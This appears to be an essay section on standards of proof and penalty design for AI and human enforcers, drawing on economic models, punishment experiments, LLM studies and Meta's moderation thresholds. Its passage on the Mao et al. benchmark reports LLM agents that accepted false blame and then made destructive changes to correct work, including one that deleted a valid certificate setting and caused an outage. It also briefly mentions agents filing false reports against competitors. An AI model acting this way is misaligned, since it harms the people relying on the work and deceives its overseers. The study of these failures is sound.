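Some borderline acts look bad on the record even though the agent had good reasons for them. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, modelled an agent that chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative. The agent has two pieces of information about whether the project will succeed. A court can later verify one, such as a test result, but not the other, such as a doctor's impression of the patient. Good-faith agents gain 1 if the project succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. Biased agents gain 1 from going ahead with the project, whether or not it succeeds. If the project fails, the court uses the verifiable information to decide whether to punish.

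The difficult case arises when the verifiable information is unfavourable. Society wants a good-faith agent to go ahead if its private information is favourable enough to outweigh the verifiable information, and a biased agent to hold back if its private information is also unfavourable. Let β₊ be the probability of success in the first situation and β₋ in the second. If failure brings certain punishment, the smallest penalty that stops the biased agent is 1/(1 − β₋), and the largest that still lets the good-faith agent go ahead is (2β₊ − 1)/(1 − β₊). A penalty achieves both aims only if it lies between these values.

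The table applies the formulas to a project with a 9 in 13 prior chance of success and private information that is right 75% of the time.

| Accuracy of the verifiable information | Smallest penalty that stops the biased agent | Largest penalty the good-faith agent will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.69 |

At 70% accuracy, any penalty between 1.32 and 1.89 stops the biased agent while still letting the good-faith agent act on what it knows. No penalty achieves this at 80% accuracy, so more accurate records make the outcome worse here. For example, a penalty of 1.19 stops both agents, and a penalty of 0.69 stops neither. When a more accurate test gives a bad result, failure and punishment are both more likely, which discourages both agents. The good-faith agent also dislikes failure itself, so the largest penalty it will risk falls faster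 than the smallest penalty that stops the biased agent.

Better private information has the opposite effect. If it is right 80% of the time and the verifiable information 75%, the range of useful penalties reopens and runs from 1.19 to 2.00. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that improving the unverifiable information never reduces efficiency. Improving the verifiable information can reduce it near the point where the two penalties cross, though a large enough improvement helps. With nearly perfect records, an enforcer can punish every failure heavily, and only good projects go ahead.

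The table assumes an enforcer that commits to punishing every failure that followed an unfavourable record. The court in their main model punishes only when it thinks the agent is likely enough to be biased, which is the cost rule applied to motives. Suppose the penalty stopped every biased agent from acting on two bad signals, while every good-faith agent still acted on favourable private information. The court would then think that those who failed had probably meant well and would not punish them, so biased agents would start acting again. The court keeps punishing only if some biased agents still act on two bad signals, or if the penalty is high enough to deter some good-faith agents. In the second case, biased agents do stop acting on two bad signals, but some projects worth trying never happen.

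Much of what an AI agent picks up from context can't be verified the way logs can. If a developer improves the logs but keeps the penalty for failure the same, good agents may start to follow the logs against their better judgement. In the formal model, the remedy is to adjust the penalty whenever the logging changes, and sometimes to drop it. Experiments are needed to show how closely trained agents would follow these incentives.

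### Penalties that rise with the strength of the evidence

With a single cut-off of 2, an act that scores 1.99 draws no penalty and one that scores 2.01 draws the full 168 points, although the evidence is practically the same. An enforcer could instead let the penalty rise with the score. In the three-type example, it might impose 50 points for scores between 1 and 2 and 134 for higher scores. The expected penalty for clear violations stays at 84. For borderline acts it is 38, about halfway between 50 under the original policy and 27 under the higher cut-off.

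If only expected penalties matter, graded penalties work worse here than a single high cut-off, because the 50-point penalty applies to scores that are no more common among clear violations than among borderline acts. An enforcer that can impose the larger penalty does better to use it only when the evidence is strong.

Graded penalties become worthwhile when harm rises faster than the penalty. Suppose harm again rises with the square of the penalty. A penalty of 18 points for scores between 1 and 2 and 156 points above 2 then deters clear violations as much as a single penalty of 168 points above 2, but it reduces the expected harm to harmless agents by about 7% and to borderline agents by about 12%. With unlimited steps, the schedule that does the least harm to harmless agents for the same deterrence makes the penalty proportional to the likelihood ratio between clear violations and harmless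 acts. This ratio is 1 at a score of 1, about 7 at a score of 2 and about 55 at a score of 3. A good graded schedule is therefore very steep, with almost no penalty for weak evidence. A penalty proportional to the posterior probability of a violation would usually be far too heavy at low scores.

The objection to any graded schedule is that an agent either broke the rule or did not. An agent that scores 1.5 deserves either the full penalty or none, so a penalty of 18 points is certain to be wrong. Grading also penalises 16% of harmless acts, compared with 2% under the single cut-off of 2, although most of these penalties are small.

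A supporter of graded penalties can answer that a single cut-off also punishes innocent agents, and punishes each of them fully. Whether it is better to penalise a few innocent agents heavily or many lightly depends on how fast harm rises with the penalty and on whether a finding of guilt is itself harmful. If even a small sanction marks an agent as a rule-breaker and leads other agents to avoid it, the smallest penalty does much of the harm and grading loses its advantage. Grading suits sanctions that leave no record, such as a short delay before the agent's next action.

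### Penalties that rise with the harm done

Penalties can also rise with the seriousness of the act, which is separate from how certain the enforcer is that it happened. An enforcer may be certain that an agent did something slightly harmful, or unsure whether it did something terrible. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scales penalties to the seriousness of a defection and assumes that the enforcer saw what happened.

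Before it punishes anyone, each agent trains a neural network to predict which action by another agent would hurt it most. Given what the agent sees, the network assigns a probability to each action the other could take, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its probability is above average, so with five possible actions the threshold is 0.2. The penalty is the action's probability divided by the highest probability in that situation, times a fixed maximum. The punisher also incurs a loss that scales in the same way.

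The agent punishes only some defections. It divides time into windows and checks whether the other agent defected less often in each window than before. The probability that it punishes a defection is 1 minus the share of past windows in which defections didn't fall. If they didn't fall in six of nine windows, the probability is one third. This is meant to limit what the agent loses by punishing agents that don't respond.

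In a public goods game, five agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and so loses 0.4. If the four others each fine an agent that holds back, contributing becomes the better choice once each fine exceeds 0.1 points. In the experiments, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when punishers gave up fairly few points to impose it, while a fine of 0.3 did so however many points they gave up, across the range tested. The learning agents thus needed fines two to three times the theoretical minimum.

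Tang and colleagues also tested four games played on a grid. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents with adaptive punishment learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than agents trained with any of the other methods. The two agents trained with one of those methods, the Classifier Norm Model, ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

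The network that identifies defections accounts for nearly all of the success. Without it, the collective reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and also fell sharply in the other three games. Removing the adaptive probability changed the collective reward by less than 0.2% in every game. But collective reward leaves out what is lost by punishing, so it would not show any reduction in that loss.

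The formulas suggest two weaknesses. Because each penalty is relative to the worst action in the same situation, the worst action always draws the full penalty, even if it is barely worse than the others. If the punisher lost 0 points from one action and 0.1 from the other, the first would draw no penalty and the second would draw the maximum. The network also learns only what hurts the punisher, so it could class fair competition as a defection.

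The adaptive probability can also undermine deterrence. In the Coin Game, the maximum fine is 1.1 points and a coin is worth 1, so taking the partner's coin gains points on average in the short run whenever the chance of punishment is below 91%. An agent that keeps taking coins after the first few fines lowers its own chance of being punished, so the rule is least likely to punish the most persistent defectors.

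An enforcer with doubtful evidence would need to add a standard of proof to this method, because the severity score doesn't indicate how likely it is that the act took place. The enforcer could use severity to set the penalty and a separate posterior probability that the act took place to decide whether to impose it. Multiplying the two into one score would treat a probable minor violation like an improbable major one.

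### What an accusation does to the accused agent

The models above count only the penalty itself as the harm of a wrongful sanction. A wrongful accusation can do further harm through what the accused agent does next. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents react when someone falsely blames them for faulty work.

The benchmark contains 365 tasks, such as maintaining code or configuring a service. Every scored run starts from work known to be correct, which the agent has either just done itself or taken over along with saved evidence for it. The agent then reads a claim, in a message or file, that this work caused a later problem. The claim doesn't suggest a remedy. The agent can't reach the systems that hold the facts refuting it, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

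In one case, a manager blamed a certificate mismatch on a security certificate setting that was valid. The agent found that no replacement existed and recognized that deleting the setting would disable secure connections to the site. It deleted the setting anyway and caused an outage. Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying a fixed set of later events, in this case 60 connection attempts, on the system as the agent left it.

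The study tested 14 recent models in the coding tool Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make a destructive change. Stronger models often damaged work even after finding evidence that supported it. Agents damaged work they had just finished more often than work with saved evidence behind it. Pressure from someone in authority was among the riskiest conditions.

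These accusations concerned faulty work, not broken rules, and no sanction followed. Mao and colleagues also designed the tasks so that the agent could not settle the question, which makes damage more likely than in everyday use. Still, the results are a reason to count more than the penalty when estimating the harm from a wrongful sanction. Suppose a wrongful sanction and a missed violation each do 10 points of harm, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If a wrongly accused agent also destroys work worth 50 points in 30% of cases, the average harm from a wrongful sanction rises to 25 points and the threshold to 0.71.

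Some of this harm occurs even if the enforcer later clears the agent, because the accusation alone can cause it. A platform that forwards every unverified report to the accused agent and asks it to correct its behaviour may do harm before anyone reaches a verdict. An enforcer can reduce the risk by asking the agent for evidence instead of a correction, and by blocking changes to the disputed work until the verdict.

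False confessions also make an agent's admission weaker evidence. If agents accept blame for 80% of real violations and 40% of invented ones, a confession has a likelihood ratio of only 2. It then raises the probability of a violation from a base rate of 20% to 33%, which is too low for any of the legal standards.

Mao and colleagues tried two remedies. A simple rule about evidence suppressed false confessions, and a software gate around the model, which used live signals from the benchmark, cut the measured harm by 74%. A deployed platform would need its own signals for detecting when an agent is about to undo correct work because of an accusation it can't check.

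## How people and language models punish when evidence is doubtful

Economists have studied what standard of proof people apply when they aren't given one. In these experiments, people play for real money and can punish each other based on evidence that is sometimes false.

### Peers who punish more when the signals get worse

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had groups of four people play a *public goods game* for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing a token raised the group's total by 0.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off.

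Players then see a signal of how much each of the others contributed. Depending on the condition, the signal is right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. When it is wrong, it shows a different number between 0 and 20, picked at random. Players know how accurate the signals are, but they can't track anyone from one round to the next. They can spend up to 10 extra tokens on punishment, and each token takes 3 from the target. In another condition, the signals are 50% accurate and nobody can punish. The researchers took their data on accurate signals without punishment from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

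They predicted that noise would make players more reluctant to punish, but the opposite happened.

| | Accurate signals | 90% accurate | 50% accurate | Accurate, no punishment | 50% accurate, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities at which players punished | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% | – | – |
| Tokens spent per punishment | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.84 | – | – |
| Average contribution | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
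| Average earnings per round | 36.7 | 35.5 | 31.2 | 35.5 | 35.3 |

(The two earnings figures of 35.5 follow from the reported contributions and punishments.)

Players punished about twice as often with 50% accurate signals as with accurate ones, though a little more mildly each time. Part of the reason is that noise makes some players' contributions look lower than they were, and players tend to punish those who appear to contribute little. When Grechenig and colleagues accounted for the gap between each signal and the punisher's own contribution, the average difference between the conditions was no longer significant.

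When signals were noisy, players also distinguished less between small and large apparent shortfalls in contributions. The regression coefficients imply that a signal less than about six tokens below the punisher's own contribution drew more punishment at 50% accuracy than when signals were accurate, while a signal further below drew less.

These results don't reveal a numerical standard of proof. Suppose a player punishes anyone whose signal is below 10. At 50% accuracy, a free-rider who contributed 5 tokens shows such a signal 72.5% of the time, and someone who contributed all 20 shows one 25% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2.9. If 40% of players are such free-riders and the rest contribute everything, the probability that a player with a signal below 10 is a free-rider is 0.66. If only 20% are free-riders, it is 0.42. The same behaviour could therefore meet or fall short of the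 preponderance standard, depending on how many free-riders the player expected.

The effect on earnings is clearer. With accurate signals, groups that could punish earned significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that couldn't. With 90% accurate signals, contributions stayed almost as high, but extra punishment cancelled the gain in earnings. At 50% accuracy, players earned about 4 tokens less per round than players who couldn't punish. They earned 5.5 tokens less than players with accurate signals, with about 3.3 of that due to lower contributions and 2.2 due to additional punishment.

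Wrongful punishment also discouraged cooperation. For each punishment point received, players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.72 tokens, while players who had contributed the average or more cut theirs by about 0.47. These responses did not differ significantly between the noise levels, so innocent players apparently made no allowance for the chance that a punishment was an honest mistake. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that punishment raises the next round's contributions only if more than about 39% of the points go to players who contributed less than average.

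But this threshold leaves out the four tokens that each point destroys, one from the punisher and three from the target. A point given to a free-rider gains the group about 0.43 tokens in the next round (0.72 × 0.6), so the free-rider would have to keep contributing more for over nine rounds to make up the loss. The group recovers the loss sooner only if the threat of punishment also keeps other players contributing.

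Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof, or even a ban on punishment, may be best where information is poor. They also argue against reducing penalties when evidence is weak, because their players did this and still did badly. Their results support restraint, but their experiment did not test a standard of proof. At 50% accuracy, every signal was equally unreliable, so players could not wait for a more reliable one.

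### Judges with nothing at stake

Players in a public goods game have reasons to punish that have little to do with the evidence, since free-riding reduces their own earnings and they may be angry. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) gave the decision to punish to a third party with no stake in the outcome.

The 504 participants formed 168 groups of three. The first player could take points from the second, in which case the second lost 10 or 20 points and the first gained 5. The third player, the judge, then saw a coloured ball and could deduct 10 or 20 points from the first player without losing any points. The ball came from an urn with mostly black balls if the first player had taken points, and from one with mostly white balls if not. In each pair of urns, the majority colour made up 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the balls. Judges stated in advance whether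 they would punish for each colour and each pair of urns. The sizes of the second player's loss and the penalty varied only between groups.

On average, the judges expected 48% of players to take points. With that base rate, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of guilt:

| Balls in the expected colour | Probability of guilt after a black ball | Probability of guilt after a white ball |
|---|---|---|
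| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Across the five pairs of urns, judges punished in an average of 64.8% of cases after a black ball and 17.7% after a white one. More reliable urns made them more likely to punish after a black ball and less likely after a white one. Neither the size of the penalty nor the size of the victim's loss significantly affected their decisions. Baumann and Friehe see this as support for the legal understanding of reasonable doubt, which concerns only the quality of the evidence. Under the cost rule, judges would require more proof for a heavier penalty and less for a more harmful act.

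The judges responded to the evidence but did not use it very well. They let 47.4% of takers go unpunished and punished 22.3% of innocent players, so about 38% of their punishments fell on innocent players. A judge who punished after every black ball and never after a white one would have made each error in about 20% of cases. The actual judges missed more than twice as many violations without protecting the innocent any better.

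Some of this reflects differences between people. Twenty-four of the 168 judges never punished, and several explained that punishment would not affect their own earnings or could not undo the taking. Punishing after a white ball can also be reasonable. A judge who expects 80% of players to take points should still put the probability of guilt at 0.73 after a white ball from the least reliable pair of urns. Judges who expected more taking were more likely to punish after a white ball.

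### Measuring the threshold itself

Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015) measured people's standard of proof most directly, in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*. They split 144 participants into pairs of one potential violator and one judge, and set aside a donation of 2,400 points (€4.80) to a children's charity for each pair. The potential violator could take the donation. In the uncertain condition, the donation disappeared half the time even if the potential violator left it alone. The judge saw only whether the money was gone and could impose a fine of 1,200 or 3,600 points, which went to the charity. Judges' pay did not depend on their decisions.

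Each session had 12 potential violators. In half of the sessions, judges stated whether they would punish for every possible number of takers in the room, from 0 to 12. This number fixes the base rate and therefore the posterior. If *k* of the 12 took the money, the probability that a missing donation was stolen is

*k* / [*k* + (12 − *k*)/2].

With three takers this is 0.40, with four it is 0.50, and with ten it is 10/11, the 10-to-1 threshold. The number of takers at which a judge starts to punish therefore shows that judge's standard of proof.

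With the smaller fine, about 40% of judges would punish at a posterior probability of guilt of 0.40, when the accused was more likely innocent than guilty. The median judge started punishing at 0.50. With nine takers, the posterior was 0.86, and 79% of judges would impose the smaller fine and 76% the larger one, so at most about a quarter required a standard as strict as ten to one.

Participants said they feel very bad when someone innocent is punished, with an average rating of 8.2 on a scale from 0 to 9. A developer who asks people or a language model how much they object to punishing the innocent may therefore learn little about the standard of proof they will apply.

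Judges required somewhat stronger evidence to impose the larger fine, which was three times the smaller one. Of the 34 judges who answered consistently about the smaller fine, 18 would impose it at a posterior probability of guilt of 0.50 or less, compared with 14 of 33 for the larger fine. The shift was statistically significant but modest. If judges minded a wrongful fine in proportion to its size, tripling the fine would raise a threshold of 0.50 to 0.75.

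### How a heavier fine weakened the evidence

When judges and violators responded to each other, the size of the fine mattered much more. The table shows the results with uncertainty. The posterior probabilities follow from the share of violators who took the money.

| | Fine of 1,200 | Fine of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Violators who took the money | 78% | 44% |
| Probability that a missing donation was stolen | 0.88 | 0.62 |
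| Judges who would punish with 9 takers out of 12 | 79% | 76% |
| Judges who would punish at roughly the actual number of takers | 79% | 48% |

Tripling the fine reduced punishment by about 31 percentage points. The reduction would have been less than 4 points if nine people had taken the money in both cases, but the larger fine deterred many violators, which made it more likely that a missing donation had vanished without being taken. Most of the apparent leniency towards people facing a heavy fine was therefore a reasonable response to a lower base rate of violations. An observer who saw only how often judges punished would have wrongly concluded that their standard of proof had become far stricter.

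Violators responded to how many judges punished. Tripling the fine cut the share of people who took the money only from 34% to 27%, because fewer judges punished when the fine was large. If seven of the 12 judges had punished under either fine, the share would have fallen to 12%. These figures come from sessions in which violators stated a choice for every possible number of punishing judges. In the other sessions they made a single choice for each fine, and far more of them took the money, as the table shows. Because the two procedures gave such different results, the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

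Uncertainty also strongly affected violators. Under the smaller fine, 17% of people took the donation when untouched donations never disappeared, compared with 78% when half of them did. This increase in theft partly offset the weaker evidence. Under that fine, judges who could not be certain of a violation were slightly more willing to punish, given the actual number of takers, than judges who could (79% versus 71%).

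### Why the two experiments disagree about penalties

Baumann and Friehe found that the size of the penalty had no significant effect on judges' decisions, while Feess and colleagues found a large effect. Much of the difference probably comes from deterrence. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, a heavier penalty did not significantly reduce taking, so judges had no reason to treat a given ball as weaker evidence of guilt when the penalty was heavier. The penalties were two or four times the taker's gain, and even the smaller one may have deterred most people who could be deterred. In Feess and colleagues' charity experiment, the smaller fine was only half the amount stolen, although punished thieves also had to give up the money.

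The remaining disagreement is about the penalty's direct effect on the standard of proof. That effect was small even where it was statistically significant, and Baumann and Friehe had only 30 to 55 judges for each combination of penalty and loss, too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. Their data also contain weak evidence of such an effect, since doubling the penalty significantly raised the chance that a taker escaped punishment when the victim's loss was small, but not when it was large.

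The way the experiments presented the choices may also have mattered. Every judge in the charity experiment faced both fines, which draws attention to their size. Baumann and Friehe's judges saw only one penalty but all the pairs of urns, and they responded to the urns. Their instructions included tables of posterior probabilities for two example base rates. In the public goods game, each player experienced only one level of noise, and noise did not make them punish less often. In all three experiments, people held back from punishing in response to a factor mainly when they could compare its levels. The three studies differ in too many other ways to establish this as the cause, but an experiment could easily test it by showing each judge a single case.

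Another difference is that the fines went to the charity, so a judge who doubted the accusation could still impose one to help children in need. Feess and colleagues consider this unlikely because participants said they strongly disliked punishing the innocent, but they punished fairly often when the posterior probability of guilt was 0.40. Some of the low thresholds may reflect generosity to the charity rather than a lax standard of proof. A version in which nobody receives the fine would test this.

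### Voting for an enforcer that never hesitates

People who distrust their own judgement, or their neighbours', can hand enforcement to someone else. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let groups vote between peer punishment and a central authority. Each of the five players in a group contributed either all or none of their 20 points. Under peer punishment, players saw each other's reported choices and could spend 1 point to take 4 from someone. Under the central authority, a computer fined everyone reported as a free-rider 16 points, and each player was charged a fixed fee of 3 points a round. Groups tried both systems before voting on them four times. In some conditions, each report had a 10% chance of being wrong.

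The central authority, a computer, fines players on the report alone, so the more free-riding it deters, the larger the share of its fines that fall on contributors. If 95 of 100 players contribute, it will on average fine 4.5 of the 5 free-riders and 9.5 of the 95 contributors, so about two thirds of its fines are wrongful. The fines still give selfish players a reason to contribute. A player who withholds 20 points gains 12, because each contributed point returns 0.4, but also raises the chance of a 16-point fine from 10% to 90%, which adds 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 points to the expected loss. At error rates above 12.5%, the fine would no longer outweigh the gain.

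When all reports were accurate, about half of the groups chose the central authority. That share rose to more than 90% when only the peers' information was noisy and fell to about 30% when only the authority's was. When both were noisy, about 70% chose the authority, even though the computer acting as the authority received no better information than the players.

Errors reduced average earnings by about 20% under peer punishment and 12% under the authority, which explains part of the shift. But some of the effect remained after Markussen and colleagues accounted for what groups had earned under each system. Although they did not measure players' feelings, they suggest that people dislike deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent, and that a wrongful punishment feels like a betrayal when it comes from another player but not from a machine.

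The preference for the authority when both systems are noisy is also uncertain. With 11 or 12 groups per condition, the increase from about 50% to 70% was not statistically significant across the four votes combined. The evidence is much stronger that noise makes peer punishment unpopular when the alternative has accurate information.

If the preference is real, it only partly supports automated enforcement. Voters may accept a machine that fines innocent people because nobody has to feel responsible for each fine. In that case, their support is little evidence that they consider the machine's standard of proof fair.

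Giving one person the decision may not have the same advantages. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Fischer, Grechenig and Meier in which only one randomly selected player could punish. Groups earned no more than under peer punishment, and noise reduced earnings in both cases, although the single punisher targeted contributors less often. In another experiment they describe, by Ambrus and Greiner, a player was punished only when a majority of the rest of the group voted for it. Groups earned more than under individual punishment, though noise still did significant harm. Requiring agreement raises the standard of proof when voters see different signals, and stops one angry or mistaken player from acting alone.

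### Language models that punish with certain evidence

All four experiments varied how reliable the evidence was. Two recent studies of language models used similar games but gave the models accurate information. These studies show how readily models punish, but not how strong the evidence must be before they do.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated agents, each a language model (GPT-3.5-turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1) with an assigned persona. Each participant or agent had 10 points and saw how someone had divided 30 points with another person. They could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of their own points, depending on the trial.

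The models punished far more than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped when the split went from equal to 16 to 14, then stayed high as the inequality grew. Price generally affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the price was higher.

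A split of 16 to 14 is close to the limit of the rule, and an enforcer that treats any departure from equality as a full violation would be very sensitive to measurement errors. If its measurements were off by one point in 30% of cases, it would punish 30% of people who divided the points equally, whereas an enforcer that ignored one-point deviations from an equal share would punish none of them. The models in this study had exact numbers, so their strictness did not lead to such mistaken punishments. It might if a developer gave them noisy readings without explaining how large the errors could be.

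The weak response to price also matters for setting a threshold. An enforcer that learns from rewards should come to follow the break-even formula, but a model that only receives the payoffs in a prompt might adjust too little when the price rises. If a developer raises the price of punishment to make such a model more careful, its behaviour may hardly change. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the other two, so later reasoning models may do better.

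Small changes to the task also affected the models' readiness to punish. In the main experiment, participants and models rated their emotions before and after each decision. When Liu and colleagues removed the ratings, punishment fell. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, while the effect in o3-mini did not differ from that in people. Whether or not the ratings reflect anything like an emotion, a developer can apparently make an enforcer more punitive by adding a question to its prompt, without changing the rule, the penalty or the evidence.

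### Punishing the wrong players

Punishing real violators excessively is a separate problem from punishing cooperative agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) simulated a public goods game with the same group size, endowment and returns as Grechenig and colleagues' experiment. The players were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and they saw each other's contributions accurately.

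When Teo added a punishment stage, agents sometimes punished contributors. The option to punish was also "inert", whereas punishment increased cooperation in the human experiments on which the game is based.

People also punish contributors, even when they know exactly what everyone contributed. Grechenig and colleagues found that some people punished players whose signals were higher than the punisher's own contribution. Economists call this *antisocial punishment* and have suggested motives such as spite. In Teo's game, the punisher gives up points and gains none in return, so self-interest is a poor explanation, though it better explains the agents that filed false reports to remove competitors. A model might misunderstand the punishment stage, or it might treat any contribution far from the group's average as suspicious, whether high or low. Whatever the cause, a stricter standard of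 proof would not prevent this kind of punishment. An enforcer that punishes contributors when the facts are certain is wrong about what counts as a violation, and more evidence would only make it more confident.

Other results from the same study raise doubts about how these models use evidence during a game. In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Yet when the largest model was asked directly and told the other players' average contribution, it raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token, depending on the sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. The typical range for human conditional cooperators is 0.5 to 0.7. Teo concludes that the models hold a fixed strategy and do not revise their beliefs during the game.

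If that carries over to enforcement, a model could give a sensible verdict on a summary of the evidence but fail to revise its verdict when the same evidence arrives round by round. However, the study is a working draft by one researcher, and it measured contributions rather than verdicts. It also tested only the Qwen family, which is now well behind the most capable models. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark defected in the final round of a game, which the Qwen models failed to do.

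### Testing a language model's threshold

Feess and colleagues' method would work on a language model with little change. A tester could describe the missing donation, state how many of the 12 people in the room took theirs, and ask whether to impose the fine. The tester would present each number of takers in a separate conversation, so that the model could not compare cases, and repeat each conversation many times. The posterior probability of guilt at which the model punishes half the time is an estimate of its standard of proof.

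A second version should give the model the posterior directly, so that the tester can distinguish a low standard from a bad calculation. Suppose a model starts to punish when only two of the 12 took the money, which gives a posterior of 0.29. Its standard may be low enough to punish people who are probably innocent, or its calculation may leave out the fact that untouched donations also disappear. If the model punishes only at 0.60 or above when given the posterior, the calculation is at fault, and the developer should compute the posterior in ordinary code. If it still punishes at 0.29, the developer has to change the standard.

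The tester could then triple the fine while keeping the number of takers fixed, which isolates the direct effect of the penalty. In people, that effect was less than 4 percentage points with nine takers. The tester could also let the number of takers fall as the fine rises, to see whether the model accounts for deterrence weakening the evidence. A final set of cases should show every contribution or donation with certainty and include plainly innocent people, because a model that punishes them has no meaningful threshold to measure.

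## Thresholds chosen in deployed enforcement systems

In social networks, sport and online games, statistical and learned systems already lead to penalties for people. Their operators have had to balance wrongful sanctions against missed violations, but they rarely publish the standard of proof they chose. More often they publish a related figure, such as the share of penalties that were correct or the share of innocent people whom the system flagged.

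### Meta's decision to require more confidence

Meta uses automated systems to look for Facebook and Instagram posts that break its rules, and it removes many of these posts before any user complains. A removal can put a strike on the poster's account, and strikes can lead to restrictions.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as part of a set of policy changes he presented as a return to free expression. He said the filters were taking down a lot of content that they shouldn't, and accepted that Meta would catch fewer violations after the change. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off, which the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market (2025) interpreted as a choice between false positives and false negatives.

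Under the cost rule, the change gives a wrongful removal more weight relative to a missed violation. Meta's integrity reports don't state the old or new cut-offs. If a cut-off had risen from 0.8 to 0.9, Meta would now be treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed violation, up from four times.

According to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta kept searching for illegal content and the most serious violations, but began to rely more on users' reports before acting on milder ones. The cost rule supports this difference, because missing a serious violation does more harm and so justifies a lower threshold. A user's report also adds a second piece of evidence, though its value depends on who filed the report.

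In the same document, Meta says that it removed millions of posts a day under the old system in December 2024, and estimates that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks.

Meta then turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and gave others additional signals. At the same time, it raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Only the higher thresholds and extra reviews raise the standard of proof. Additional signals improve the evidence, which can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations.

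Meta also began using language models to apply a second cut-off at the other end of the scale, taking posts out of the queue for human review when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. Reviewers then spend more of their time on likely violations, but a violation taken out of the queue by mistake gets through without anyone looking at it.

Some users can now also undo part of the penalty. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a scheme that removes a user's first strike for a non-severe violation, and any resulting restrictions, if the user completes a short course on the rules. The scheme removed more than two million strikes, and nearly half of the users who answered a survey said they hadn't known the rule. A strike that a user can easily remove does less harm if it was wrongful, so the cost rule requires less proof for it than for a lasting strike.

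### What happened to wrongful removals

Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. It later reported that by the second quarter they had fallen by more than 75%, measured weekly.

These figures count mistakes, so they depend on how much Meta removes as well as how accurately it does so. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and action on bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. An enforcer that halves its removals without choosing them any better also halves its mistakes. If American removals fell by half, a 75% cut in mistakes would mean that the wrongful share of removals also halved.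 Meta also reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts, but both would fall with the number of removals even if accuracy stayed the same.

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) provided a better measure, the worldwide *precision* of removals, meaning the share that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the averages at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. The wrongful share of removals on Instagram therefore fell from up to 13% to about 8%. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision between 80% and 90%, so it is unclear how far the wrongful share has fallen since the old policy.

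The improvement wasn't steady either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. A carefully chosen threshold doesn't protect against such faults.

Meta measures precision by having people label a sample of removed posts as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, and that the measurement covers most but not all enforcement actions. Meta is therefore checking its own decisions against its own rules. If the labellers misread irony or a regional dialect in the same way as the original reviewers, the removal counts as correct.

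Appeals could reveal some of those errors, but only if users can add information the reviewers didn't have. In October 2025 the European Commission found that the internal complaints system of Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain why they disputed a decision or submit evidence. Meta has since promised a text field and up to three attachments, and the Commission has made the promise binding, according to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*. If users can't add explanations or evidence, reviewers can only reread the same record, which can correct a careless reading but helps much less when the record lacks context.

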